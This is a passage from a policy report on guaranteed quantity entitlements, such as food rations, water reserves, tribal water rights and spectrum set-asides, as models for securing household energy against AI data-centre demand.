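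The price effect is harder to carry over to energy. In Mexico, the government bought food elsewhere and drove it into the villages, which increased the local supply. Giving every household a right to 300 kWh does not increase the supply available to households unless the government also adds power stations or takes electricity from other users. A public supplier might lower prices in a town with one dominant power company, or in a market where a few firms sell most of the compute, but only by adding capacity of its own.

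### Rice at a fixed price in India

India's Public Distribution System sells rice and wheat to nearly a billion people, well below the market price, through more than 500,000 shops. Because the state fixes its own price, the subsidy grows faster than the market price. A right to buy 20 kg of rice at 5 rupees a kilo is worth 100 rupees when the market price is 10 rupees a kilo, and 200 rupees when it is 15.

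Gadenne and colleagues tested whether this protects people, using surveys of more than 500,000 households over ten years. When the market price of rice rose 10 percent, the share of households that got enough calories fell by 1.3 percentage points, equivalent to about 16 million people. The fall was entirely among the poorer half of the population.

They then studied the period from 2003 to 2012, when states cut the subsidised price and let more households into the system. An extra 100 rupees of subsidy, about the average among households that received any, raised calories per person by 6.4 percent. It also weakened the link between market prices and calories by 68 percent, and they estimate that a subsidy of 147 rupees would have removed the link.

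States chose when to expand, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But calories were not already rising before households became eligible, and the results remain after allowing for election cycles and India's large public employment scheme. Gadenne and colleagues also found that changes in income and local food prices were far too small to explain the result. This is the best evidence here that a right to a quantity keeps people's consumption steady when the price moves. The theory that such a right is worth most when money matters most applies equally to a pensioner's heating. The study had no group that received cash indexed to the price of rice, so it can't show that rice would have worked better than a well-run indexed payment.

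The study by Gadenne and colleagues also does not show how much of the state's grain reached the right people. Critics have long accused the system of corruption and of missing the poor. The researchers measured the subsidy by the rice that households obtained, so their estimate excludes grain that officials or shopkeepers diverted. A programme could insure its recipients well and still lose much of the grain the government buys.

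### Indonesia replaces sacks of rice with a card

Indonesia's government ran an experiment on this problem. Its Rastra programme entitled 15 million poor households to 10 kg of free rice a month, worth about $7. The state delivered the rice to villages, often in 50 kg sacks, and local officials often shared it among many more households than the rules allowed. The rice was also of poor quality, sometimes dusty and full of stones.

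In 2017 the government began replacing the sacks with a debit card that could buy a similar value of rice and eggs from private shops. For 2018 it had money to switch only some of the 105 districts that were ready, so it chose 42 at random and left the other 63 until 2019. *Electronic Food Vouchers* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) uses the delay to compare the two systems among 53 million people.

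| | Effect of cards compared with delivered rice |
|---|---|
| Aid to a household that received any | 85 percent more |
| Chance that a poorer household received any aid | 16 percent lower |
| Chance that a better-off household received any aid | 49 percent lower |
| Total aid to poorer households as a group | 46 percent more |
| Poverty among the poorest 15 percent | 20 percent lower |

The card helped mainly because officials couldn't divide it. Nearly everyone who received aid now got the full amount. But some poor households that were not on the official list had been getting a share of their neighbours' rice, and they now got nothing. *Food vs. Food Stamps* (Banerjee and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, found that the overall share of aid that went missing did not change, so the gain came from who received the aid and not from a reduction in theft.

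The cards also cost less to run, at 0.75 to 2 percent of the benefits paid, compared with 4 percent for rice. Across the country, the switch to cards left rice prices unchanged, but in the most remote quarter of villages it raised them by 3.5 percent, probably because the government no longer sent rice there. Poor households in those villages were still better off because they received so much more aid.

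This result reflects a change in delivery, so it doesn't show that money works better than goods. The card could buy only rice and eggs, and more than 97 percent of households already ate more rice than the programme gave them, so few would have spent unrestricted cash very differently. Electricity has an advantage in delivery because a utility can credit 300 kWh to a household's meter without any official handling it, and an AI provider could credit an account in the same way. The people at risk of missing out would be those not on the list, such as tenants whose landlord holds the only electricity account in the building.

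### Iran swaps cheap energy for cash

Before December 2010, petrol in Iran cost the equivalent of 10 US cents a litre and diesel 1.6 cents. Officials estimated that price subsidies, over 90 percent of them for fuel, cost more than $100 billion a year, and that 70 percent of the money went to 30 percent of the population, because better-off people used more.

Iran's government raised the prices of fuel, power, water and some other goods by between 75 and 2,000 percent. At the same time, it began to pay nearly everyone 455,000 rials (about $45) a month (Karshenas and Tabatabai, *Universal Basic Income by Default*, 2019). An average household's payments came to two thirds of the minimum wage. The government had first planned to leave out the richest 30 percent, but it dropped the plan after many households protested about how it had classified them.

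Enami and Lustig report in *Inflation and the Erosion of the Poverty Reduction Impact of Iran's Universal Cash Transfer* that the swap's direct effect was initially to cut the poverty rate from 22.5 to 10.6 percent. Equal cash payments were worth more to a family without a car than cheap petrol had been. Iran's experience therefore does not support providing unlimited cheap energy. It also does not show how well an equal ration of energy would have worked, because the government never tried one.

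The payment stayed almost the same in rials while prices rose, with inflation reaching 40 to 45 percent by 2013. Inflation halved the payment's value over the first five years, according to an Economic Research Forum column. Enami and Lustig calculate in *The Wrecking Force of Inflation* that the payment initially reduced rural poverty by 21.9 percentage points, but by only 11.0 points five years later. By 2019 Karshenas and Tabatabai judged that inflation had largely wiped out its purchasing power.

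The government had much more trouble cutting the payment openly. In 2016 parliament passed a law that would have removed about 24 million recipients, but the government removed only 5 million and had to restore 1.5 million of them after complaints. In 2018, after unrest in about a hundred cities, it dropped another plan to exclude millions. The payment still reached 93 percent of households in 2020, according to *Social protection in Iran*. Inflation took away most of the payment's value for everybody, even though politicians had been unable to take the payment away from a third of the population. This fits the suspicion that a sum of money is easier to erode than a quantity that people can count.

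### How much of the damage did sanctions do?

International sanctions tightened within a year of the reform. Economic activity fell sharply, the currency collapsed and prices rose. Osman, Mostafavi-dehzooei and Knippenberg (2025), in *Recent Welfare Dynamics in Iran*, find that sanctions and the pandemic later reduced incomes and increased poverty, especially in 2018 and 2019. Extra cash payments partly offset these effects. The form of the payment therefore can't be blamed for all of this hardship.

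Suppose prices triple and wages double. Wages then buy a third less, whether the state hands out cash, petrol or nothing. A fixed cash payment buys two thirds less, but a right to 50 litres of petrol still provides 50 litres if the filling station has them. Wages lose buying power because of sanctions and the wider economy, while the payment loses it because it is fixed in rials. Cash indexed to prices would also have avoided the second loss.

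Enami and Lustig's rural figures come closest to isolating the second loss because they measure the payment's own effect on poverty. They don't isolate it completely, because when incomes fall, the same payment may lift a different number of people over the poverty line.

Indexing the payments would also have needed money. The first-year payments came to 6.1 percent of GDP, more than the higher energy prices brought in. Further price rises and larger payments were planned, but those stages were dropped. So Iran began with something close to a rent dividend and ended up with a fixed sum. Inflation would have done much less harm if the payment had stayed linked to energy revenue and energy prices had kept up with other prices.

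### Iran's food coupons in 2025 and 2026

Iran also subsidised food. From 2018 the government sold foreign currency at a cheap fixed rate to importers of food and other basic goods. It abolished that policy in May 2022 and gave households targeted cash instead. The electronic coupons of 2025 and 2026 appear to continue this shift from supporting importers to supporting shoppers, though it is less clear whether they replaced the cash or added to it. Aslani (2026), in *From Removing Preferential Currency Rates to Raising Gasoline Prices*, blames the end of the cheap exchange rates, along with higher petrol prices, for adding to inflation. Aslani writes for Iran News Update, which is openly hostile to the government.

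Although the coupons look like rations, they work like cash that people can spend only on certain goods, because each has a limit in rials and doesn't guarantee a quantity of food. Radio Farda's *غلبه گرانی بر ارزش کالابرگ* reports that in July 2026 a member of parliament complained that the government had lengthened the list of eligible goods from 11 to dozens instead of raising this limit. The list had grown to include pizza cheese and, in some places, bottled water. A longer list gives families more choice but doesn't help those who can no longer afford the meat that was already on it.

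Food inflation had passed 113 percent by November, according to Amiri (2026), in *Iran's Soaring Food Inflation and Medicine Crisis Push Workers and Pensioners Deeper Into Poverty*. At that rate, a coupon with a fixed limit buys less than half as much food after a year. Miller (2026), in *Iran Regime's Food Voucher Scheme Excludes Millions as Living Costs Continue to Soar*, adds that the scheme leaves out millions of people. Both write for the same hostile site, so their claims deserve some caution, though the complaint in parliament is consistent with them. The government seems to have accepted that the coupons were too small. Republika's *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar* (2026) reported that the government was preparing larger ones in October as a US blockade squeezed the economy.

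A coupon for 2 kg of chicken would still have bought 2 kg through all this, but only if the shop had chicken and the state paid the shopkeeper the difference, and a blockade makes both harder. Iran produces its own energy, so energy might have been easier to guarantee than imported food, provided the country's refineries and power stations could meet the demand.

### Whether supply can respond

*Cash Transfers and Inflation* (Allen and Gentilini, 2025) reviewed twelve studies and found that cash usually doesn't push up prices, contrary to a common criticism. In Kenya, Egger and colleagues studied payments equal to 15 percent of the local economy and found that they raised prices by about 0.1 percent. A later estimate, which allows for higher prices spreading to the comparison villages, is still only 1.3 percent. Sellers responded to the extra spending by bringing in more goods.

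The exception was in the Philippines, where Filmer and colleagues found that a cash programme did not change the prices of rice and sugar but raised the price of eggs by 6 percent in places where more than 65 percent of households qualified. Rice keeps and travels well, but eggs break and spoil, so sellers could not easily bring in more. By making eggs more expensive, the programme raised the stunting rate by 11 percentage points among children there whose households received no cash.

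How well cash works for electricity depends on the local grid. Where power stations and lines have spare capacity, more demand brings more supply, as with rice, and cash should work well as long as it keeps up with the price. Where the line into town is full, electricity is more like eggs, and extra cash can't bring in more of it. If households are the main buyers there, most of the money goes into a higher price, and people who just missed qualifying end up worse off, like the Filipino families who got no cash.

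If data centres are the main buyers, their bids set the price. Cash for households would hardly affect it, but the payments would have to be large enough to match those bids. None of these programmes faced such a rich outside buyer. The Indian evidence comes nearest, because families there faced price rises they had not caused, and a right to a quantity at a fixed price protected them from most of the damage. Such a right would suit the town with the full line better than cash, provided the utility set aside the power and every resident received the right.

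## Water held in trust: a claim that ranks before private rights

A utility that reserves power for residents needs a legal ground for refusing a data centre that offers to pay more, and that ground must still hold if a later government wants to sell the reserved power. Water law has dealt with this problem for over a century through prior claims, which entitle their holders to water before other users receive any.

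### What the state holds and why it can't give it away

Under the public trust doctrine, an American state holds its navigable waters and the land beneath them in trust for the public. The idea goes back to Roman law, which treated running water and the seashore as common to everyone. The state may let private parties use the water and sell some of the land, but it keeps a duty to protect public uses. Those uses were originally navigation, trade and fishing. California's courts later added recreation, scenery and wildlife habitat.

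The leading case on what a state may give away is *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892). Illinois had granted a railway company 1,000 acres of lake bed, virtually the entire Chicago waterfront, and took the grant back four years later. The US Supreme Court sided with the state. It held that a legislature may grant small parcels for wharves and docks, since these help people use the harbour, but may not give away the whole waterfront for good, because later legislatures could then no longer protect the public's interest there. The state might owe the railway for its improvements, but it could resume control whenever it judged best.

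The California Supreme Court's *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983) extended this reasoning to licences to take water from streams. The case concerned Mono Lake, a salt lake near Yosemite that feeds huge numbers of migratory birds. In 1940 state officials let Los Angeles take almost all the water from four of the five streams that supply the lake. By 1979 the lake had fallen 43 feet and lost more than a quarter of its area, and environmental groups sued.

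The officials of 1940 regretted the damage but thought they had no choice, because state law declared domestic use to be the highest use of water and the city wanted the water for its homes. The law set no limit on how much a city could claim for its households. A rule that put residential electricity first could go wrong in the same way if it did not limit how much each home could claim.

The Court reached its decision in four steps:

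1. The trust protects the lake, so it also restricts what people do to the streams that feed it, even though no boat could use them.
2. California's cities and farms depend on moving water over long distances. The state may therefore license a diversion even if it harms the lake.
3. Before granting such a licence, the state must consider the harm, and it must protect public uses "whenever feasible".
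4. The duty continues after the state grants the licence. The state can revisit even a decision that it made carefully, and no licence holder acquires a permanent right to harm the trust.

The fourth step defeated Los Angeles's argument that its licence gave it a permanent right to the water, whatever happened to the lake. In earlier cases about shoreline land, California's courts had also refused to compensate owners when the state enforced the trust, because those owners had never held the land free of it.

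The state's lawyers wanted "trust uses" to include anything that served the public. The Court refused, because the trust would then have placed no restriction on the state. It added that the state could not free land from the trust merely because doing so would raise tax revenue. This would be important for any trust over energy, since data centres also bring in tax revenue.

The Court also confirmed that any member of the public may sue to protect the trust. Otherwise only the government, which had granted the licences, could have enforced the trust.

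### Mono Lake since 1994

The judgment did not order Los Angeles to leave any particular amount of water in the streams. *Saving Mono Lake* (Ryan, 2025) describes how further lawsuits by the fishing group CalTrout and others helped turn the principle into limits. A county court halted the diversions in 1989, according to *Mono Lake Modeling* (2026) by the State Water Board, California's water regulator. In 1994, after 43 days of hearings, the Board ordered that the lake rise to 6,392 feet above sea level, which it expected to take 20 years.

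How much water the city may take depends on the height of the lake. The State Water Board's *Mono Lake Basin* page sets out one schedule for the recovery period and another for afterwards. The figures are in acre-feet (one acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres).

| Lake level | Yearly limit until the lake first reaches 6,391 feet | Yearly limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6,377 feet | 0 | 0 |
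| 6,377 to 6,380 feet | 4,500 | 0 |
| 6,380 to 6,388 feet | 16,000 | 0 |
| 6,388 to 6,391 feet | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 6,391 feet | Does not apply | All water not needed for fish, up to 167,800 |

The recovery schedule allows the city more water than the later schedule at every lake level between 6,377 and 6,391 feet. On 1 April 2026 the lake stood at 6,382.75 feet, which allowed the city 16,000 acre-feet. Under the later schedule it could not have taken any. The recovery schedule has no expiry date and stays in force until the lake reaches its target.

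As a safeguard, the 1994 decision required the Board to hold a hearing on whether to change the licences if the lake had not reached 6,391 feet by September 2014. The lake was still below that level at the deadline, and twelve years later the Board had still not held the hearing. The lake fell to about 6,378 feet in December 2022, according to the State Water Board (2023), before wet weather raised it again.

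Voluntary restraint did not work either. In 2024 Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, told the city's water department to take only 4,500 acre-feet. The department took 11,000, according to *April 1 Mono Lake level* (2026) by the Mono Lake Committee, which campaigns for the lake and is not a neutral source. This broke a political commitment but not the law, because the department's licences allowed more. The Committee's *State Water Board to hold Mono Lake hearing in 2025* reported that the Board responded by planning a hearing, but the Board did not hold it that year.

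On 17 March 2026 the State Water Board told its staff to prepare for a hearing on whether to change the diversions, according to its *Notice Requesting New Mono Lake Information* (2026). The Board held workshops on the lake's condition in June. According to the latest report, in the Mono Lake Committee's *Mono Lake Newsletter* for autumn 2026, the hearing's formal launch was approaching as the year drew to a close.

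### The argument over further cuts

The Board acted after receiving a study it had commissioned from climate scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles. The scientists estimated that the lake would be about 4 feet higher without the city's diversions, and that climate change has lowered it by about 2.6 feet. They found that stopping the diversions would roughly double the chance of reaching the target within 20 years. These figures come from press reports quoted in the Mono Lake Committee's *State Water Board’s March 17, 2026 meeting on Mono Lake makes headlines* (2026).

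The Committee says elsewhere that the diversions have had twice the effect of climate change, but the ratio in these estimates is about one and a half. The estimates also imply that the lake would have missed its target even if the city had taken no water, because it would have been 4 feet higher but still about 5 feet short.

The city's case is in LADWP's *Mono Basin Water Rights* (2026), a letter to the Board from the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power. It makes several points:

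- The city has already cut its exports from the basin by about 85 percent since 1994.
- In a separate modelling exercise, the lake took 26 years on average to reach 6,391 feet with the diversions and 22 years without them.
- The alternatives are unreliable and expensive. The regional supplier expects treated water to cost over $3,100 an acre-foot by 2036, and more than half of the department's customers live in disadvantaged communities.
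- UCLA's study relied on a statewide model that nobody had calibrated to the Mono Basin, so the researchers had to correct its results to match the lake's history.

The two sets of modelling results conflict less than the two sides suggest, because a four-year difference in the average can greatly change the odds of meeting a 20-year deadline.

Ring, of the California Policy Center, adds that the lake's acute crisis is over and that replacing the water would cost $80 million a year. At $2,500 an acre-foot for recycled water, replacing 16,000 acre-feet would cost $40 million. Ring doubles this because the city mixes Mono water with an equal amount of salty Colorado River water and would supposedly lose the use of both. Even $80 million is only about $20 a year for each of the city's four million residents. Ring also points out that evaporation removes ten times as much water from the lake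 each year as the city does. But the city's 16,000 acre-feet, spread over the lake's 70 square miles, is about 4 inches a year, which adds up over three decades.

Katz (2026), a former president of the city's water commission, proposes a compromise: Los Angeles would pause its diversions but keep its licences, and resume diverting in a drought or an emergency. A recycling plant due to open in late 2027 would help replace the diverted water. LADWP warns that output above 20 million gallons a day still needs regulatory approval, which could take years. But 20 million gallons a day is about 22,400 acre-feet a year, already more than the city may take from the Mono Basin. The plant would make a pause feasible, though it would leave the city less recycled water to replace its other imports.

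Thirty years of this dispute show how much depends on the phrase "whenever feasible". Heydinger, writing about the earlier litigation, complained that courts and agencies had been unable to strike the balance it requires. The trust has still achieved a good deal. The city took nearly 100,000 acre-feet a year in the 1970s, and the lake now stands about 10 feet above its lowest point. The trust worked best when a court or regulator used it to set a limit, in acre-feet, on how much water the city could take. The target for the lake carried no automatic penalty and was not met on time.

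### A trust in water gives nobody a quantity

The public trust protects uses that people share, such as a view or a fishery, but it does not entitle any person to any amount of water. At Mono Lake it reduced the amount available to households in Los Angeles, which would have to rely on other laws to guarantee their supply.

A state that placed its electricity in a similar trust could reopen a contract with a data centre decades after signing it. This would be useful if AI made energy far more valuable than anyone had expected. But a household that could not pay its bill would gain nothing directly, because it would have no claim to 300 kilowatt-hours or any other amount. Companies may also build less, or demand higher returns, if they fear that the state will reopen their contracts. The California Supreme Court accepted that a city's reliance on its licence should count in any new decision,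 but it did not let that reliance prevent one.

### South Africa's Reserve and its free water

South Africa combined a public trust with a quantity of water for each person. Its National Water Act of 1998 ended private ownership of water and made the national government the trustee of the country's water. Before the government allocates a river's water to farms, mines or factories, it must set aside a Reserve. One part of the Reserve covers the basic needs of the people who depend on that river, including drinking, cooking and washing, and the other part keeps the river healthy. The government can license only what remains. If it has to reduce an existing user's share to fill the Reserve, that user can't claim compensation.

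The share of water reserved for basic needs is usually small. South African regulations set the minimum at 25 litres per person per day. At that rate, a town of 100,000 people needs about 900,000 cubic metres a year, enough to irrigate only about 115 hectares of farmland at 8,000 cubic metres per hectare. Ranking basic needs first takes little water from other users when the amount per person is modest.

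But the Reserve only keeps water in the river. Municipalities are responsible for getting it to people, and since 2001 national policy has been for them to provide each household with 6,000 litres a month free, enough for eight people to have 25 litres a day each. The regulations also require a tap within 200 metres of the home, a flow of at least 10 litres a minute, and no more than seven full days a year without water for anyone. A right to energy could likewise specify the permitted hours of interruption as well as the number of kilowatt-hours.

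The allowance is weak because it goes to households rather than individuals. Four people sharing 6,000 litres a month get 50 litres a day each, but sixteen people on one plot get 12.5. Crowded plots are common in poor districts such as Phiri, in Soweto, where Johannesburg began installing prepaid meters in the early 2000s. The meters shut off the water once a household had used its free 6,000 litres, unless it had bought credit. The city had a serious revenue problem, because Soweto took at least a quarter of the water that the city's water company bought but brought in only about 1 percent of the company's revenue.

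Five residents of Phiri challenged Johannesburg's water policy under South Africa's constitution, which gives everyone a right of access to sufficient water. The High Court ordered the city to provide 50 litres per person per day, and an appeal court reduced this to 42. In *Mazibuko v. City of Johannesburg* (2009), the Constitutional Court rejected both figures and upheld the meters. The constitution requires the state to take reasonable measures within its available resources, and the Court held that judges should not decide how much water is sufficient. It found the city's policy reasonable, partly because the city kept revising it.

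The city did make its policy more generous to its poorest residents during the case, and the Court acknowledged that the litigation had contributed to this. But the constitution specified no amount of water that residents could rely on. The only figure in law was the government's own minimum, which the city was already meeting on paper. Johannesburg and Cape Town both later restricted the free allowance to households registered as poor. A future government could narrow a guaranteed block of energy in the same way unless the law stated both the amount and who was entitled to it.

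Delivery has become a bigger problem than the size of the allowance. In 2023 South Africa's Department of Water and Sanitation reported that municipalities lost or failed to bill for about 47 percent of their water. It also found that 46 percent of water supply systems had poor or bad results in tests for harmful microbes. Ranking ahead of a mine doesn't help a family whose tap is dry for days. The cause is often a leaking pipe or an insolvent municipality, and the river may have plenty of water.

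### Tribal water rights in the United States

The treaties and agreements that created Native American reservations rarely mentioned water. In the dry western states, water rights normally go to whoever first puts the water to use, and when a river runs low the oldest right is filled first. Suppose one user has an 1888 right to 40 units, a farmer has an 1895 right to 50 and a city has a 1920 right to 50. If the river has only 60 units in a dry year, the first user gets all 40, the farmer gets 20 and the city gets nothing.

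*Winters v. United States* (1908) gave tribes early priority in claims to water. Settlers in Montana were taking water upstream of the Fort Belknap reservation, created in 1888, and argued that they had begun using it before the tribes did. The US Supreme Court ruled for the tribes. The reservation was meant to let them live by farming, and its land was nearly worthless without irrigation, so the Court concluded that the agreement creating it must also have reserved water. Such a right dates from the reservation's creation at the latest, and a tribe does not lose it by leaving the water unused.

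The judgment protected the tribes' use of the river but did not settle how much water they could claim in the long run. In *Arizona v. California* (1963), the Supreme Court approved a formula based on practicably irrigable acreage, meaning the reservation land that could be irrigated at reasonable cost. Five reservations on the lower Colorado River had about 135,000 such acres and received rights to about 900,000 acre-feet a year. The formula depends on land rather than population, so a large tribe in the mountains may receive less than a small one on a flat plain. In 2001 Arizona's highest court ruled that the formula could not be the only test and that judges should also consider a tribe's population, culture and economic plans.

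Many tribes waited decades to learn how much water their rights covered. Montana's legislature did not ratify an amount for Fort Belknap until 2001, 93 years after the tribes won their case. Meanwhile, the water kept flowing to farms and cities with later rights, which paid the tribes nothing for it. The federal government was supposed to protect tribal water, but it was also building dams and canals for the settlers who competed for it. Even a tribe with a settled right often had no canals of its own. It could not easily lease the water to someone who did, because leasing to users outside the reservation generally requires the consent of Congress. The Colorado River Indian Tribes, who hold the largest of the five rights from 1963, did not get general permission for such leases until January 2023.

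Tribes have therefore often settled for a smaller quantity in exchange for federal money to build pipelines and treatment plants. People in the field call this trading "paper water" for "wet water". The trade makes sense for a tribe that could never afford to use its full entitlement, but the tribe gives up part of a valuable right to get infrastructure that other communities received without giving up any rights.

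*Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023) shows that a right to water may be of little use if no one has a duty to deliver the water. The Navajo Nation argued that its 1868 treaty obliged the federal government to assess its need for water and make a plan to meet it. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. The majority held that the treaty reserved water for the Nation but did not require the government to take active steps to secure it. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the Nation was asking the government only to identify the water it held on the Nation's behalf. He noted that people on the reservation use about 7 gallons of water a day at home, while the average American uses 80 to 100.

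### Making a prior claim enforceable

A household's claim to energy would need a specified amount, because without one a court has to decide what is feasible or reasonable. The judges in Mazibuko declined to set a figure, and California has argued over feasibility for four decades. The amount should also be in force from the start. Fort Belknap's tribes had a strong water right for 93 years before Montana agreed on its size, and by then other people had built farms and towns that depended on the same river.

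The claim would also need a rank. Ranking by priority date works well for tribes because most competing users arrived later, but it would work badly for a household right created in the 2030s, when many data centres would already have contracts. Such a right should rank first whatever its date, as South Africa's Reserve does, and legislators should put that rank in law before companies sign long contracts.

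Someone other than the government must be able to sue, because the government may have made the deal that causes the shortage. But the Navajo Nation sued and still lost, because the treaty did not require the government to take steps to secure water for it. A law that guaranteed 300 kilowatt-hours a month would therefore have to name the utility that must supply them and specify who pays for the lines and power stations. Electricity is easier to guarantee than water on a remote reservation, because most homes in rich countries already have a working connection. But the utility would also have to reserve enough capacity to meet the claim, since a connection is no help when there is too little power.

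## Radio spectrum set aside for chosen holders

Governments have long reserved some radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carries broadcasts, phone calls and mobile data, for holders who would lose an open auction. Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same place interfere, so a regulator decides who may use which frequencies. A spectrum licence lets its holder transmit on a band of frequencies, measured in megahertz (MHz), in one area for a fixed number of years. It is a right to a physical quantity, like a household's right to 300 kWh, except that companies usually hold it.

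The US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), has auctioned licences since 1994. Congress worried that established companies would buy everything, so it told the FCC to spread licences among many kinds of applicant, including small businesses. Regulators have three main ways to do this:

- A closed block, or set-aside, is a part of the spectrum for which only a named class of holders may bid.
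- A bidding credit is a discount for favoured bidders. With a 25 percent credit, a company that wins with a bid of $100 million pays $75 million.
- Instalment payments let favoured bidders pay over several years, usually at a low rate of interest.

Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues (2011) show in *Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services* why an open auction can favour established companies even when a newcomer would use the spectrum just as well. Suppose a phone company holds the only licence in a region and the regulator auctions a second one. Each licence earns $100 million if one company has both, but $60 million if two companies compete. A newcomer will bid up to $60 million. The established company earns $200 million from both licences if it wins and $60 million from its existing licence if it loses, so it will bid up to $140 million. Most of the extra $80 million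 comes from not having a competitor.

If the regulator reserves the second licence for newcomers, they bid against each other until the price reaches $60 million. The state collects about as much as it would in an open auction, and customers get a second phone company. Like an established phone company bidding for spectrum, an AI company could have a motive to buy more electricity than it needs if this kept the power from a rival.

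### Cheap credit and the C block

In 1995 and 1996, when the FCC sold licences for a new generation of mobile phones, it reserved the C block, 30 MHz in each of 493 areas, for companies with annual revenue below $125 million and assets below $500 million. Winners paid 10 percent at the start and the rest in instalments over ten years, with only interest due for the first six. The interest rate was roughly the US government's own borrowing rate.

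The winning bids came to $10.2 billion, or about $45 for each person living in the licence areas. Large companies had paid $15 a person in cash for similar blocks a year earlier. Moore (1997), in *Impending Defaults by Winning Bidders in the FCC's C Block Auction*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, estimated that the easy terms cut the real cost of the bids by 40 percent, to about $25 a person. For example, a company might bid $100 and borrow $90 of it from the government at 6.5 percent, when it would have to offer private investors 17 percent. Discounted at 17 percent, all its payments are worth only about $59.

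Small down payments also encourage gambling. Suppose a licence will be worth either $160 or $40, with equal odds. A company that pays in full at the start should bid no more than the average, $100. A company that puts down 10 percent and can walk away from the debt breaks even at a bid of about $145, because it gains about $15 if the licence is worth $160 and loses only its deposit of about $15 if the licence is worth $40. Careful companies drop out, and the winners are those most likely to default.

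The three largest winners went bankrupt and the fourth failed to make its down payment. Together they accounted for about three quarters of the money bid. The largest, NextWave, had bid $4.74 billion. It was founded to take part in the auction and counted as a small business, although its backers included Qualcomm and Sony. The FCC suspended payments for a while but refused to forgive much of the debt, because doing so would have been unfair to companies that had stopped bidding when prices rose beyond what they could afford.

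NextWave filed for bankruptcy in June 1998. A bankruptcy court decided that the licences had been worth only about $1 billion when the company took on the debt, and let the company keep them for that price, but an appeals court reversed the decision. The FCC declared the licences cancelled for non-payment and auctioned the spectrum again. The new bids came to $15.85 billion, according to the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief, *FCC v. NextWave and Artic Slope v. NextWave*.

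The government never collected that money. In January 2003 the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that NextWave could keep its licences (UPI, 2003), because the Bankruptcy Code forbids the government to revoke a bankrupt company's licence for failing to pay a debt like this one. Under the terms of every licence, it would cancel automatically if the holder did not pay, but bankruptcy law overrode those terms. Justice Scalia wrote that the FCC had preferred to sell on credit and cancel after a default, when it could have protected itself as other lenders do.

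NextWave returned 75 percent of its licences in a settlement and in 2005 sold the rest to Verizon, one of the largest carriers, for $3 billion. Most of the C block had gone unused for almost ten years. A few small winners did better, and at least two were serving customers by 1997.

The FCC has since stopped selling licenses on credit, and winners in its June 2026 auction had about a month to pay in full. If a government gave a company cheap power in return for supplying households and the company went bankrupt, the government would face the problem the FCC had with NextWave, unless the law explicitly protected the households' claim.

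### DISH and the two very small businesses

Bidding credits create a different problem, because a large company can get the discount through a small one. The small company is then a nominee holder, an eligible firm that holds a right for the benefit of someone ineligible. Large carriers had backed small bidders in several earlier auctions, and the FCC had tightened its rules in response.

In the AWS-3 spectrum auction, which ended in January 2015, companies with average annual revenue of $15 million or less got a 25 percent discount. Two new companies, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, won 43.5 percent of the licences with bids of $13.3 billion and claimed discounts of about $3.3 billion. When they applied to take part, they had no officers or directors and almost no revenue. DISH Network, a satellite television company with revenue of over $13 billion a year, owned 85 percent of each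 and financed about 98 percent of their bids. These details come from Judge Millett's 2022 appeals court opinion in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*.

An 85 percent stake did not disqualify the companies by itself, because small firms need investors to build expensive networks. The FCC asks who controls a company in practice, and adds the controller's revenue to the company's own. Its test dates from 1963 and has six parts:

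1. Who can use the equipment?
2. Who runs daily operations?
3. Who makes policy decisions?
4. Who hires and fires?
5. Who pays the debts and expenses?
6. Who receives the profits?

The FCC decided that DISH was the answer to all six questions. DISH was to build and run both networks, and neither company could pay an employee more than $200,000 a year without DISH's permission. The two companies had also coordinated their bids with DISH and with each other.

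The companies' right to sell themselves to DISH effectively forced them to sell, although it looked like a protection for them. Five years after getting its licences, each company would have 30 days to sell itself to DISH at a guaranteed profit, free of debt. If it refused, billions of dollars of loans would fall due within two years. DISH could prevent it from borrowing enough to build a network, and for ten years could stop its managers from selling to anyone else. The FCC concluded that both companies would have to sell, so in effect DISH had controlled them since the auction.

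The FCC refused the discounts in August 2015. The companies paid full price for some licences and defaulted on 197 others, according to Wireless Estimator's *D.C. Circuit will not reverse FCC's ruling*. In 2017 an appeals court agreed that DISH was in control but held that the FCC should have given the companies a chance to change their contracts. The new contracts removed many of DISH's powers but gave it a new veto over leasing the licences. The companies' own expert had named leasing as one way they could become independent. The FCC refused the discounts again in 2020, the appeals court upheld this in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. By the 2022 judgment, SNR's other owners had sold their shares to DISH, as the FCC had predicted.

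DISH's chairman, Charlie Ergen, called the refusal a setback for an emerging competitor. This was partly fair, because DISH was new to mobile phones and might have put pressure on the established carriers. But Congress had created the discount for small businesses, and a critic quoted in RCR Wireless' *Dish-backed firms lose $3.3 billion in bidding credits, FCC confirms* said the two companies had used it to outbid real local providers from Nebraska to Vermont.

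### Who bought the returned licences in 2026

The FCC sold 200 AWS-3 licences in an auction that closed on 23 June 2026. Northstar and SNR had returned nearly all of them. The auction raised $3.57 billion, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). The winners and amounts are from Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction*.

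| Winner | Licences | Winning bids |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 82 | $3,162 million |
| T-Mobile | 102 | $278 million |
| AT&T | 10 | $121 million |
| SpaceX | 2 | $8 million |
| Three smaller companies | 4 | $3 million |

The three largest carriers bought 99.7 percent of the spectrum by value. Discounts for small and rural bidders totaled $541,250, according to the FCC's *Auction 113*. By late August the FCC had granted 199 of the 200 licences.

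Up to $3.3 billion of the auction proceeds will repay a Treasury loan for removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from American networks, according to Stan's *A US spectrum auction just raised $3.5B* (2026). The bids passed $2.9 billion, so DISH's owner, EchoStar, does not have to make up any shortfall, according to Inside Towers' *AWS-3 Auction Concludes with All 200 Licenses Sold*. The two companies had already paid hundreds of millions of dollars in interim penalties.

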